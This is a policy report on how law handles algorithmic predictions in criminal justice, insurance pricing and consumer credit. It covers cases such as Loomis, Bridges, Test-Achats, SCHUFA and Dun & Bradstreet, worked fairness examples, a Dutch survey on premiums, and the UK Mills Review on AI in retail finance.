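In the United States, the leading case on risk scores is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis objected that a Wisconsin judge had considered his COMPAS score at sentencing. He argued that this violated due process because the company kept its method secret, because he had a right to an individual sentence, and because the score took gender into account. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) sets out the four warnings it required with any such score:

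- The company does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies suggest that it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep monitoring and adjusting the tool as populations change.

The court also said that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, as *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) notes. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far judges should discount the score. The objection about gender is weakened by the fact that ignoring gender can make women look more dangerous than they are. In Broward County, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of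 men.

In the EU, the 2016 directive on data protection in policing and criminal justice bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National law can authorise exceptions, but must at least give the person a right to human intervention. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, its main rule is limited by the word "solely", so it usually doesn't apply when an officer looks at an automated match before making an arrest.

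The AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality traits, a ban that applies the principle of individual suspicion to software. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. A reoffending score that also uses other evidence is probably lawful but high-risk. Place-based prediction generally falls outside the ban because it doesn't assess individuals. The Act also restricts live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people and suspects in serious crimes. *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

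The UK has no statute written for police face recognition. The Home Office's *Options assessment* explains that in the *Bridges* case of 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted that common law powers and a patchwork of legislation give police a legal basis for using it. But the court found that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras.

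On 4 November 2026, after a public consultation, the government announced it would legislate. Under its plans, police could use live face recognition only where they believe wanted people may be present, and independent testers would have to check the technology for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the framework to other public bodies, and a separate code would cover shops.

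None of this is law yet. The Police Reform Bill had still not reached Parliament when the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) was published on 17 November. The commissioner welcomed the plans but asked how they would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. Meanwhile, the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans. Liberty (2026), a human rights group, said the safeguards should have come before the cameras.

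### Are existing procedural rights enough?

Those who think so can point out that a defendant has a lawyer, a hearing and a right of appeal, which a rejected loan applicant lacks. Judges often overrule the scores, and in the first randomised field trial the scores had little effect. Arresting someone without adequate grounds is already unlawful, so Williams had a claim without a new statute. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement Detroit police agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. In *Bridges*, too, a court applied old principles to new technology. A detailed statute might weaken protection if it authorised uses that judges would otherwise have restricted.

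This case is fairly convincing for trials, but much weaker for what happens before them. *Triage Score* (2026) describes how judges in Utah make the first decision on bail from paper files, without a live hearing, so the defendant can't dispute a score at that point. Someone police stop because of a false match and release ten minutes later will probably never go to court. People who live on a heavily patrolled street have no individual decision to appeal. A right to challenge evidence is also less useful when a company keeps its method secret, or when the defence doesn't know that an investigation began with a face recognition search.

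Figures from police trials are also inconclusive. The Home Office reports that fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, and that crime there fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Without a similar area for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. The arrest figure also leaves out people the police stopped by mistake.

The test therefore supports new rules for particular uses, mostly before trial. The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles alone is easy to justify, because that use conflicts with the principle of individual suspicion however accurate the predictions are. Risk scores don't call for a ban, since judges have to estimate risk anyway and sometimes do it badly. But a defendant should be able to find out how the score works, and a court should not use one that nobody has tested on the local population. Lawmakers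 also need to choose openly which errors the tool should equalise across groups, because it is mathematically impossible to satisfy every measure of fairness at once and a software company has no mandate to choose.

The clearest legal gap in Britain is in face recognition, and a statute would fill it better than waiting for more cases like *Bridges*. The statute should specify who can go on a watchlist and require police to have evidence independent of the match before they arrest someone. Place-based prediction needs a more modest rule, requiring police forces to regularly compare the software's map with data that patrols do not generate, such as surveys of crime victims. Neither the AI Act's ban nor the British plans for face recognition include such a rule.

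## What does it show for insurance?

In insurance, even correct predictions can do harm. An insurer that knew exactly which drivers would crash would charge them the full cost of their crashes, and nobody else would need cover. Police predictions do harm mainly when they are wrong, as when Detroit police arrested Robert Williams because facial recognition software had matched the wrong face.

### How a risk pool works, and how it breaks up

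To set a premium, an insurer collects facts about the applicant, such as the type of car, and places the applicant in a risk pool with people who share those characteristics. It then uses past claims to estimate what that group will cost. Insurers call this underwriting.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers, has no overheads and makes no profit. Most of the drivers are low-risk, but 100 each cost six times as much as a low-risk driver.

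| | Average claims per year | One premium for everyone | Separate premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 low-risk drivers | €400 | €600 | €400 |
| 100 high-risk drivers | €2,400 | €600 | €2,400 |
| Total for all drivers | €600,000 | €600,000 | €600,000 |

An insurer that can't tell high-risk drivers from low-risk ones charges everyone 600 euros. Once it can, the price falls to 400 euros for each low-risk driver and rises to 2,400 euros for each high-risk driver. If none of the 100 high-risk drivers can afford more than 1,500 euros, they all lose their cover, even though the insurer has made no mistake. Where car insurance is compulsory, they can no longer legally drive.

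The single premium also has a weakness, which economists call adverse selection. Drivers who know they are low-risk may decide that 600 euros is too much and leave. If 300 of them do, average claims among the remaining 700 rise to about 686 euros, and the insurer has to raise the premium. If another 300 then leave, the average rises to 900 euros. In the worst case only the high-risk drivers remain, and they pay 2,400 euros after all.

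Compulsory insurance keeps low-risk drivers in the market, but they can still switch insurers. A competitor that learns to recognise them can offer them cover for 450 euros and leave the first insurer with the expensive customers. An insurer that wants to keep one broad pool can't easily do so alone, but a law that binds all insurers can protect it.

Ordinary errors also matter, because a low-risk driver whom the insurer wrongly places in the expensive group overpays by 2,000 euros a year. More data should make such errors rarer, but it also means that more people pay the full cost of their own risk.

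### Two views of a fair premium

Supporters of actuarial fairness think a premium should match the customer's risk. Walters made an early case for this in 1981, arguing that the insurer takes over an individual's risk of loss, so the price should depend on the losses it expects from that individual. On this view, the single premium is unfair to careful drivers, who pay 200 euros a year towards other people's accidents. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022) observes that, with new technology, individual pricing has come to seem fairer than pooling.

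Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, applies a similar idea to groups. Premiums should predict claims equally well for each group, but average premiums may differ between groups. If one group's claims average 700 euros and another's 500, it is fair for the first group to pay more.

People who favour solidarity see insurance as mutual aid, in which the lucky help to pay for the unlucky, so low-risk customers are meant to subsidise others. They argue that nobody chooses to be old or to have a hereditary illness, so nobody should have to bear the cost alone. Public health insurance in Germany and the Netherlands partly follows this principle. Private insurers are businesses, but governments license them and often require people to buy insurance, which gives the public some claim to set conditions.

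Much of the dispute is about whether people choose their risks. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone could have declined, from brute luck, such as being hit by a meteorite. Insurers would respect that distinction if they charged more for speeding but not for a hereditary illness. But many risks fall in between. A nurse who drives home tired after a night shift has taken a risk, but may have had little choice.

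Actuarial fairness also isn't enough to make a premium fair. Until the 1950s, American life insurers used separate mortality tables for Black customers, arguing that they died sooner on average. Few people would now call those premiums fair, however good the statistics were. People also don't have a single "true" risk that a premium could match. An older driver with a light car seems cheap to insure if the insurer considers only the car, and more expensive if it also considers age.

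### More data about groups, or a tracker in the car

Van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes (2024), in *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation*, distinguish two ways insurers can use AI to set prices. In data-intensive underwriting, the insurer analyses more data or new kinds of data, such as bank transactions, web searches or a selfie from which software estimates the customer's age. It still prices people by group, but the groups get smaller. In behaviour-based insurance, the insurer monitors individual customers and adjusts their premiums to what they do. For example, a car insurer may use a device in the car to record speed and braking, or a life insurer may offer a discount to customers whose step counters show that they walk a lot.

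Both uses are less common in Europe than the publicity suggests. One British insurer uses machine learning to pre-approve life insurance customers from bank and credit data, but most European insurers seem hesitant, according to van Bekkum's doctoral thesis, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reprints the joint paper. Behaviour-based car insurance, which requires expensive tracking of individuals, caught on early in Italy and the UK but remains rare in the Netherlands.

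**Data-intensive underwriting** makes indirect discrimination more likely, because an insurer that tests many new characteristics may pick one that correlates with ethnicity. Direct discrimination can also happen unexpectedly. A Dutch insurer refused home insurance to people who lived in caravans, and the national equality body held that this was direct ethnic discrimination because of its effect on Roma.

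Van Bekkum and colleagues also give four signs that a price difference may be unfair even if it is legal:

- Customers can't influence the price. Some Dutch insurers charged different car premiums for house numbers such as 11A and 11B. In 2022 a consumer organisation found neighbours of the same age and sex, with the same car, whose premiums differed by up to 200 euros a year.
- The characteristic seems irrelevant. In a hypothetical example, cars of a certain colour have more accidents because they blend in with the houses in some cities. The insurer has found a real cause, but the customer sees only that the colour raises the price.
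- Poorer people pay more. A Dutch life insurer wanted to charge more in poor postcodes because people there die younger. It asked the equality body, which ruled in 2014 that the plan was lawful, since income is not a protected characteristic.
- Some people can't get cover. An insurer may refuse them, price them out, or advertise only to others, as the Dutch insurer Promovendum does by presenting itself as a company for the highly educated.

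The harm from exclusion depends on the product and the alternatives. Losing health insurance is much worse than losing pet insurance, and a refusal does little damage if ten competitors would accept the customer. The Dutch Association of Insurers monitors premiums and refusals for signs that groups are becoming uninsurable, and had not found any when van Bekkum and colleagues wrote.

Behaviour-based insurance does better on the first two signs. Most drivers can brake more gently, and they can see why it matters. Discrimination also seems less likely. If women drive more carefully and so pay less on average, a man can get the same price by driving as carefully as they do. But a discount for walking is useless to someone in a wheelchair, and only national law protects them against disability discrimination by insurers.

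Monitoring by insurers could help or hurt poorer customers. Office workers may have more time to exercise, but postal workers walk all day. Richer people can more easily afford to turn down a discount to keep their privacy. Monitoring can also bring people into the market, since many young British drivers could not afford car insurance without a tracker. But bad drivers may find cover unaffordable if every insurer demands one.

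It is less clear that tracked drivers cost the insurer less. In a 2017 survey by the reinsurer Swiss Re, safer drivers with tracking policies filed 2% to 5% fewer claims than drivers without them, but each claim cost 3% more on average. That works out to total claim costs between roughly 2% lower and 1% higher. If that is typical, actuarial fairness would not justify much of a discount.

### What Dutch people found fair

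For *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) surveyed Dutch adults about both kinds of practice. Of the 1,102 people who completed the online questionnaire, they excluded 96 who took less than four minutes and six who failed both attention checks. One more withdrew, leaving 999.

Respondents read short scenarios, mostly about car insurance, and rated their agreement with "I think this practice is fair" from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). These are the average scores.

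| What determines the premium | Fairness |
|---|---|
| Driving behaviour, recorded by a tracker | 3.30 |
| Price of the car | 3.17 |
| Age | 2.76 |
| Top speed of the car | 2.30 |
| Life insurance: living in a poorer neighbourhood | 2.19 |
| Postcode | 2.14 |
| Life insurance: walking more than 10,000 steps a day | 2.07 |
| Burglary insurance: living where burglaries are common, so that poorer people pay more | 1.78 |
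| Gender | 1.73 |
| Colour of the car | 1.62 |
| A letter in the house number | 1.55 |
| An odd or even house number | 1.45 |

Only the tracker and the price of the car scored above the neutral 3. (The article's discussion lists top speed instead of price, but the data in its appendix show otherwise.) Respondents also disliked policies reserved for one group, such as lawyers, hairdressers or the unemployed. These all scored between 1.78 and 1.88, whether the group was rich or poor.

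People who saw more logic in the practices tended to find them fairer, as did people who thought customers could influence the premium, though the link with logic was much stronger. Someone who distrusts insurers may give low ratings on every question, so this doesn't prove that a good explanation would persuade customers that a practice is fair.

Respondents accepted individual pricing for driving but not for walking, which counts against the idea that the public has embraced it. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues suggest that people may feel less able to control how much they walk, or may do exercise that a step counter doesn't record. The results don't show clear support for solidarity either, because respondents thought it fair to charge more to insure an expensive car.

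The sample was varied but not fully representative: it had too many people with a mid-level education and too few with little education. Respondents could also call a practice unfair without having to choose between a fairer system and a lower premium for themselves. Someone who called the step-counter policy unfair may well buy it if it is cheaper. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues don't think that lawmakers should ban whatever people dislike. The survey is better evidence of which practices need justifying than of which need banning.

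### What the law covers in Europe

EU law is strictest about sex and ethnic origin. The 2004 directive on equal treatment of women and men in goods and services banned premiums that differ by sex, but let member states exempt insurers whose statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011) the Court of Justice struck down that exemption, and since 21 December 2012 insurers have had to ignore sex when setting premiums for new contracts. The Court objected that the exemption had no time limit, so it could permanently defeat the directive's aim of equal premiums. It did not have to find the statistics wrong, so equal treatment took priority over actuarial accuracy, at least for sex.

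Ethnic origin has similar protection, but an insurer can't check its prices for indirect discrimination without knowing its customers' ethnic origin. The GDPR in principle forbids insurers to collect that data. The AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but the version adopted in 2024 limited the exception to high-risk systems, as van Bekkum explains. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed widening the exception.

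Car and home insurers fall outside that high-risk class. D'Ardis, in *EIOPA consults on draft opinion on AI governance and risk management*, notes that the only insurance-specific use the Act classes as high-risk is risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover. Even for those types of cover, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues find that the Act neither bans nor clearly regulates the practices in their survey. A car insurer that prices by house number has hardly any duties under the Act.

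General insurance law covers some of what the AI Act does not. In August 2025 EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, issued guidance to national supervisors in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025), the opinion explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither prohibits nor treats as high-risk. Its topics include fairness, record-keeping, explainability and human oversight. The AAE welcomed the role it leaves for actuaries' skills. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) stresses that the opinion introduces no new rules.

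The existing Insurance Distribution Directive requires firms to act "honestly, fairly and professionally" in their customers' best interests. *Fair Active Learning* (2021) cites the directive as a reason to check models for bias. A determined supervisor could ask whether pricing by house number meets the directive's standard. But an insurer would reply that the number predicts claims, and the directive doesn't specify which idea of fairness applies.

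Article 22 of the GDPR may help people when an insurer automatically refuses them essential cover, and member states can adapt it to the sector. As Zuiderveen Borgesius mentions, Germany has a special provision on automated decisions in insurance. It mainly makes automation easier. For instance, insurers can decide claims without human involvement when they grant the customer's request in full.

### Colorado's duty to test

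In 2023 the association of American state insurance commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI that individual states can issue. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes the bulletin's main demand, that insurers test their models for errors, bias and possible unfair discrimination.

Colorado already had a 2021 insurance law, separate from the state's general AI law. It covers external consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity, and the algorithms that use such data. Insurers may not use either in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, religion, sex, disability or several other characteristics. Roughly, a practice is unfair if it correlates with such a characteristic and disadvantages the group more than the practice's link to insurance costs can justify. The insurance commissioner writes detailed rules for one type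 of insurance at a time, starting with life insurers in 2023 and adding private car and health insurers in 2025.

This approach makes insurers look for discrimination themselves, so it doesn't rely on customers seeing each other's premiums. Testing for race is still difficult because insurers rarely record it. Testers often estimate it from data such as surnames and addresses, which can distort the results. Colorado's law also has the same gap as European law. Income isn't on its list, so an insurer may charge poor people more if the difference doesn't follow race or another listed characteristic.

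### What a ban on proxies would cost

Removing a protected characteristic from the data does not remove its influence. Suppose women have average claims of 400 euros and men 600, whichever of two car models they drive. The models are equally popular, but women make up 80% of the drivers of model A and 20% of the drivers of model B. An insurer that ignores sex and prices by model will charge

- model A: 0.8 × 400 + 0.2 × 600 = 440 euros
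- model B: 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 600 = 560 euros

The cars are equally safe, so the difference of 120 euros exists only because the model reveals the driver's likely sex. Actuaries have developed "discrimination-free" prices to remove this effect. In the version that Lindholm and colleagues proposed in 2022, the insurer estimates claims for each sex separately, then averages them using the same shares of women and men for every car. If x stands for the permitted characteristics and d for the protected one, then

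price when ignoring d = sum over d of (expected claims given x and d) × P(d given x)

discrimination-free price = sum over d of (expected claims given x and d) × P(d)

Half of all drivers are women, so both models now cost 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 600 = 500 euros. If model B were more dangerous and added 100 euros to everyone's claims, it would cost 600 euros, so the insurer can still charge for real differences between cars.

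This method makes premiums less accurate. When the insurer ignores sex, premiums differ from expected claims by 64 euros on average. Under discrimination-free pricing they differ by 100 euros, because every woman pays 100 euros too much and every man 100 euros too little. An insurer also has to know the protected characteristic to remove its effect on premiums, so insurers could not comply with a law that required such prices but forbade collecting the data.

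Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, likewise use protected characteristics to model the risk but not to set the price. Their method makes the smallest change to the model's probabilities that stops small changes in a protected characteristic from affecting the premium. It keeps expected losses the same so that premiums still cover claims. With several protected characteristics, there may be no change that works for all of them. Miao and Pesenti then find one for each characteristic separately and combine them as a compromise. Lawmakers who protect many characteristics should therefore not assume that insurers can fully neutralise all of them.

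A regulator could instead require that premium classes contain similar shares of each protected group. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, prove that these shares can only become so similar if everyone still pays exactly for their own risk. Suppose that an ethnic minority makes up 10% of the low-risk drivers in the first example and 50% of the high-risk ones. Premiums of 400 and 2,400 euros then create two classes with those shares. To bring the shares closer together, the insurer has to put drivers with different risks in the same class, and some premiums will no longer match the driver's risk.

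Hansen and colleagues also consider surcharges and rebates between classes. Two sets of classes can be equally similar in composition but need very different distortions of individual premiums to achieve the same result for a protected group. A regulator that sets one numerical limit for all insurers therefore can't tell from that limit alone how much it will distort their customers' premiums.

### Which gaps are worth closing?

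Europe has mostly adequate rules on paper for sex and ethnic origin, but it lacks a way to find violations. A testing duty like Colorado's, with strictly controlled access to ethnicity data, would help more than another ban.

Unfair differentiation is the larger gap in the law. European non-discrimination law generally allows insurers to charge poor people more, to use characteristics that customers find absurd, and to price high-risk customers out of the market. Members of the Dutch parliament have considered making income a protected characteristic. In Radboud University's *Consumers consider price discrimination by insurers to be unfair*, van Bekkum calls this treating the symptoms, because an algorithm will use other characteristics instead. That is a good argument against only deleting income from the data, but a weaker one against a discrimination-free price, which also removes the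 effect of proxies for income. Insurers would then have to ask customers what they earn.

Not every gap in the law needs a new law. Charging more for certain house numbers is mostly a nuisance if competitors ignore the number, like the surcharge for users of a certain web browser. A modest rule could require car and home insurers to give a plausible reason for each characteristic they use. It would reduce accuracy somewhat and would not satisfy everyone, as the example of the car's colour shows, but it would stop insurers from using correlations they can't explain.

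Losing essential cover is much more serious, and here the law can limit the premium without restricting the data insurers use. In the first example, a cap of 1,500 euros would keep the 100 high-risk drivers insured and leave a shortfall of 90,000 euros. Covering it would add 100 euros to the premium of each of the 900 low-risk drivers, who would then pay 500 euros, still less than in the single pool. Insurers would have a reason to turn the capped drivers away, so the law would also have to make insurers accept them or share their losses. Before adopting such a rule, lawmakers should find out whether people are losing cover, and the Dutch monitoring suggests that so far they are not. If they start to, a cap will work whichever characteristics the insurers' software has found.

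## What does it show for consumer credit and retail finance?

A lender that refuses a loan may leave the applicant better off, because a loan someone can't repay adds debt to whatever trouble they were already in, whereas an insurer that refuses a high-risk customer usually leaves that customer worse off. This makes it harder to say which lending decisions the law should prevent.

### Four purposes that pull in different directions

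Responsible lending rules require lenders to check whether an applicant is likely to repay, to keep people out of debts they can't manage. Other rules protect the soundness of banks, which lend mostly their depositors' money. Both give lenders a reason to refuse an applicant when repayment is doubtful.

Freedom of contract normally lets a lender turn down a risk it dislikes, but this conflicts with equal access to credit. Someone who can't borrow may be unable to replace a broken boiler, and lenders are not allowed to refuse people because of their sex or ethnic origin.

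The law requires lenders to predict who will repay, so lawmakers can't sensibly ban those predictions. They can instead regulate which data lenders use, how accurate the predictions must be and what a rejected applicant can do.

### How a score becomes a refusal

A credit agency collects records about people, such as unpaid bills and existing debts. For each person, it works out how often people with similar characteristics repaid and turns the result into a score. Lenders buy the score and set a cut-off. They may refuse everyone below it and charge more to people just above it.

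Wrong decisions harm applicants and lenders but do not directly harm the credit scoring agency. Lenders that lose money on its scores can switch to a competitor, but the people it wrongly marks as bad risks are not its customers. The agency therefore has a stronger commercial reason to avoid overly generous scores than overly harsh ones.

A shared score also makes it more likely that an applicant wrongly refused by one lender will be refused by others. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of reliable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will refuse only one reliable applicant in 1,000. If they use the same score and cut-off, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Shopping around normally protects people from one lender's mistake, but it would not help these 100 applicants.

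### SCHUFA: who makes the decision?

Splitting the work between a credit agency and a lender created a legal problem, which the Court of Justice of the EU addressed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some allegedly incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it claimed trade secrecy for the factors and their weights. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

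The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She went to court, and the judges in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

The CJEU held that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. It took the conditions of Article 22 one at a time:

- The GDPR does not define "decision", but its recitals say that the word may include a "measure". The CJEU considered this broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
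- SCHUFA produced the score automatically, which nobody disputed.
- The score affected applicants significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low one led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

The CJEU then considered what would happen if only the bank were treated as making a "decision". SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it, so the applicant would have a right to an explanation that she could not get from either company. The judges called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and used it as a reason to read "decision" broadly.

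They also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An agency whose scores play this role therefore needs to qualify for one of the exceptions, such as the one for scoring authorised by a national law that protects the people scored.

The ruling is narrower than it may seem. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. If a bank gives real weight to other evidence, the scoring agency may fall outside Article 22 again. The judgment sets no percentage at which reliance on a score counts as strong, and an agency may not know how heavily each client relies on its scores.

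The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether a section of Germany's data protection act authorised the scoring, and did not itself decide that SCHUFA had broken the law. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because that section regulates the use of a score but not its production. The section does set some sensible limits, requiring that the data be demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and that a score not rest exclusively on addresses. It would therefore rule out the crude model that refuses everyone in a postcode where 80% pay late. A lender could get round the limit on addresses by adding other relevant data, even if the postcode still largely determined the score.

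### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what does the applicant get to know?

Once a credit score counts as a decision, someone has to explain it. The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy enough. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

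In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained its logic properly. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had already done enough, although the agency had provided nothing further. A Viennese court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert thought the agency should also have to list scores calculated with the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

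The CJEU chose a less technical standard. An agency must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. In an invented example, an agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had paid two phone bills on time. She could then check whether she had paid them late.

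The CJEU held that when the agency claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant can see. The agency can't withhold everything by calling its method secret, and Austria can't keep a rule that generally puts business secrets ahead of access.

This is a good answer for someone whose file contains a mistake. It helps less if the data are correct but the model treats a whole group unfairly, since an explanation of one score doesn't show how other people fared. Even a perfect explanation doesn't give a person the right to the phone contract. The CJEU also ruled more than five years after the Austrian court had first found in CK's favour, and few people would pursue a 10-euro contract for that long.

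### A sector rule from November 2026

Courts can interpret the word "decision" in Article 22 broadly, but they can't remove the word "solely". EU legislators avoided that word when they revised the Consumer Credit Directive in 2023. Since 20 November 2026, the new rules have given consumers a right to human intervention whenever a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. The right therefore applies even if an employee made the final decision.

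Human intervention has three parts here. The consumer can get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, put her own case, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision on the loan. If the lender rejects her application, it must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

The directive also bars lenders from using sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks in the assessment. It requires the assessment to serve the consumer's interest in avoiding irresponsible lending and excessive debt, which makes the first question of the test unusually easy to answer.

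Like other sector rules, this one has limits. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros, but not mortgages, which have their own directive. It also doesn't treat an ordinary phone subscription as credit, because the customer pays for the service as she receives it. CK would therefore still have had to rely on the GDPR. A phone company and a lender may turn people down because of the same score, but only the cross-sector law protects both applicants.

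How much the right to a review helps borrowers also depends on what the reviewer considers. An employee who uses the same score and cut-off as the software will probably reach the same decision. The directive will do more good if lenders let reviewers consider evidence that the software left out, such as a new job, and record how often reviews change the result.

### The United States: reasons for everyone, but a weaker ban on discrimination

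American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, but it has long had a sector rule that is simpler to use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal and must either give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, another statute requires it to identify the agency and disclose the score.

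These duties apply whether a person or a computer refused the loan, so no one has to argue about how much the human contributed. But they don't include a right to have someone reconsider the case. An American applicant may learn that "length of employment" counted against her and have no way to make the lender look again.

Reasons given to individuals also reveal little about discrimination. Suppose a lender marks people down for changing address often, and members of an ethnic minority move more because they are more likely to rent. Each rejected applicant gets an accurate reason but can't tell from it that the practice affects the minority more. For decades Regulation B dealt with such cases through an "effects test", the credit version of disparate impact, which did not require proof of intent.

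In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed the effects test from the regulation. Under the new wording, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The CFPB reasoned that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, and that these words don't refer to the effects of an action, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the rule severely weakens the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

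The change took effect on 21 July 2026. Two advocacy groups and two companies sued in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case is pending (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The parties' written arguments run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB. Lenders work under the revised regulation unless a court sets it aside.

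Disparate impact claims are still available for American home loans, because the Supreme Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, a separate statute. For car loans and credit cards, however, the federal rule now mainly covers intentional discrimination. It is therefore poorly suited to statistical models, which can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. European regulators can now study these markets to see whether a ban on indirect discrimination matters for credit scoring.

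### The Mills Review: a regulator examines its whole sector

The UK has come closest to applying the full three-question test to one sector. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions, focus groups, a survey of more than 5,000 British consumers, a comparison of other countries' approaches, and meetings with firms, consumer groups, academics and regulators.

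Mills concluded that the overall framework "remains sound". It relies on broad duties instead of rules about particular technologies. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including products that offer fair value. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for parts of a firm's business, so they can't blame the software. The firms that responded wanted to know how these duties apply to AI but did not ask for different ones.

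The main reservation concerns AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a firm or customer with little supervision. Mills describes five stages of AI use. A person first uses AI as a tool, then works alongside it, then decides on its recommendations, then approves actions it has prepared, and finally only monitors it as it acts within set limits. The table simplifies the review's judgement of where each set of rules has problems.

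| Rules | Stage where applying them gets harder | Stage where they come under real pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | A person approves what AI prepares | AI acts and a person monitors |
| Consumer Duty | A person approves what AI prepares | AI acts and a person monitors |
| Boundary between regulated advice and general guidance | AI recommends and a person decides | A person approves what AI prepares |
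| Definition of which activities the FCA regulates | A person and AI work together | AI recommends and a person decides |
| Rules on keeping services running | AI is only a tool | A person approves what AI prepares |

A customer might let an agent move her savings whenever it finds a better rate. She agrees once, but the agent then makes thousands of small decisions, and she may lose money before she notices a mistake. It may be unclear whether she, her bank or the agent's developer should bear the loss. Payment rules were also written on the assumption that a human approves each transaction.

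About 26% of people in the survey trusted general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and many didn't realise that the usual routes to compensation would not apply. A bank needs the FCA's permission to give a personal recommendation, but a chatbot may give much the same recommendation from outside the FCA's jurisdiction. Another risk is that many lenders relying on similar models might all withdraw from the same kind of customer at once, as in the example of the three lenders.

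Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA's board:

1. Review within three to six months how people use general AI tools for their finances, and whether the boundary of regulation should move.
2. Coordinate better with other regulators in Britain and abroad, including on incidents that hit many firms together.
3. Track how much firms delegate to AI, and clarify how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime apply.
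4. Expand the FCA's AI Lab so that it can evaluate models itself.
5. Set out how AI agents can prove who they act for, what the customer has authorised and who is liable.
6. Use AI to supervise firms and spot risks that no single firm can see.
7. Develop a free, trustworthy AI service that helps the public with money matters.

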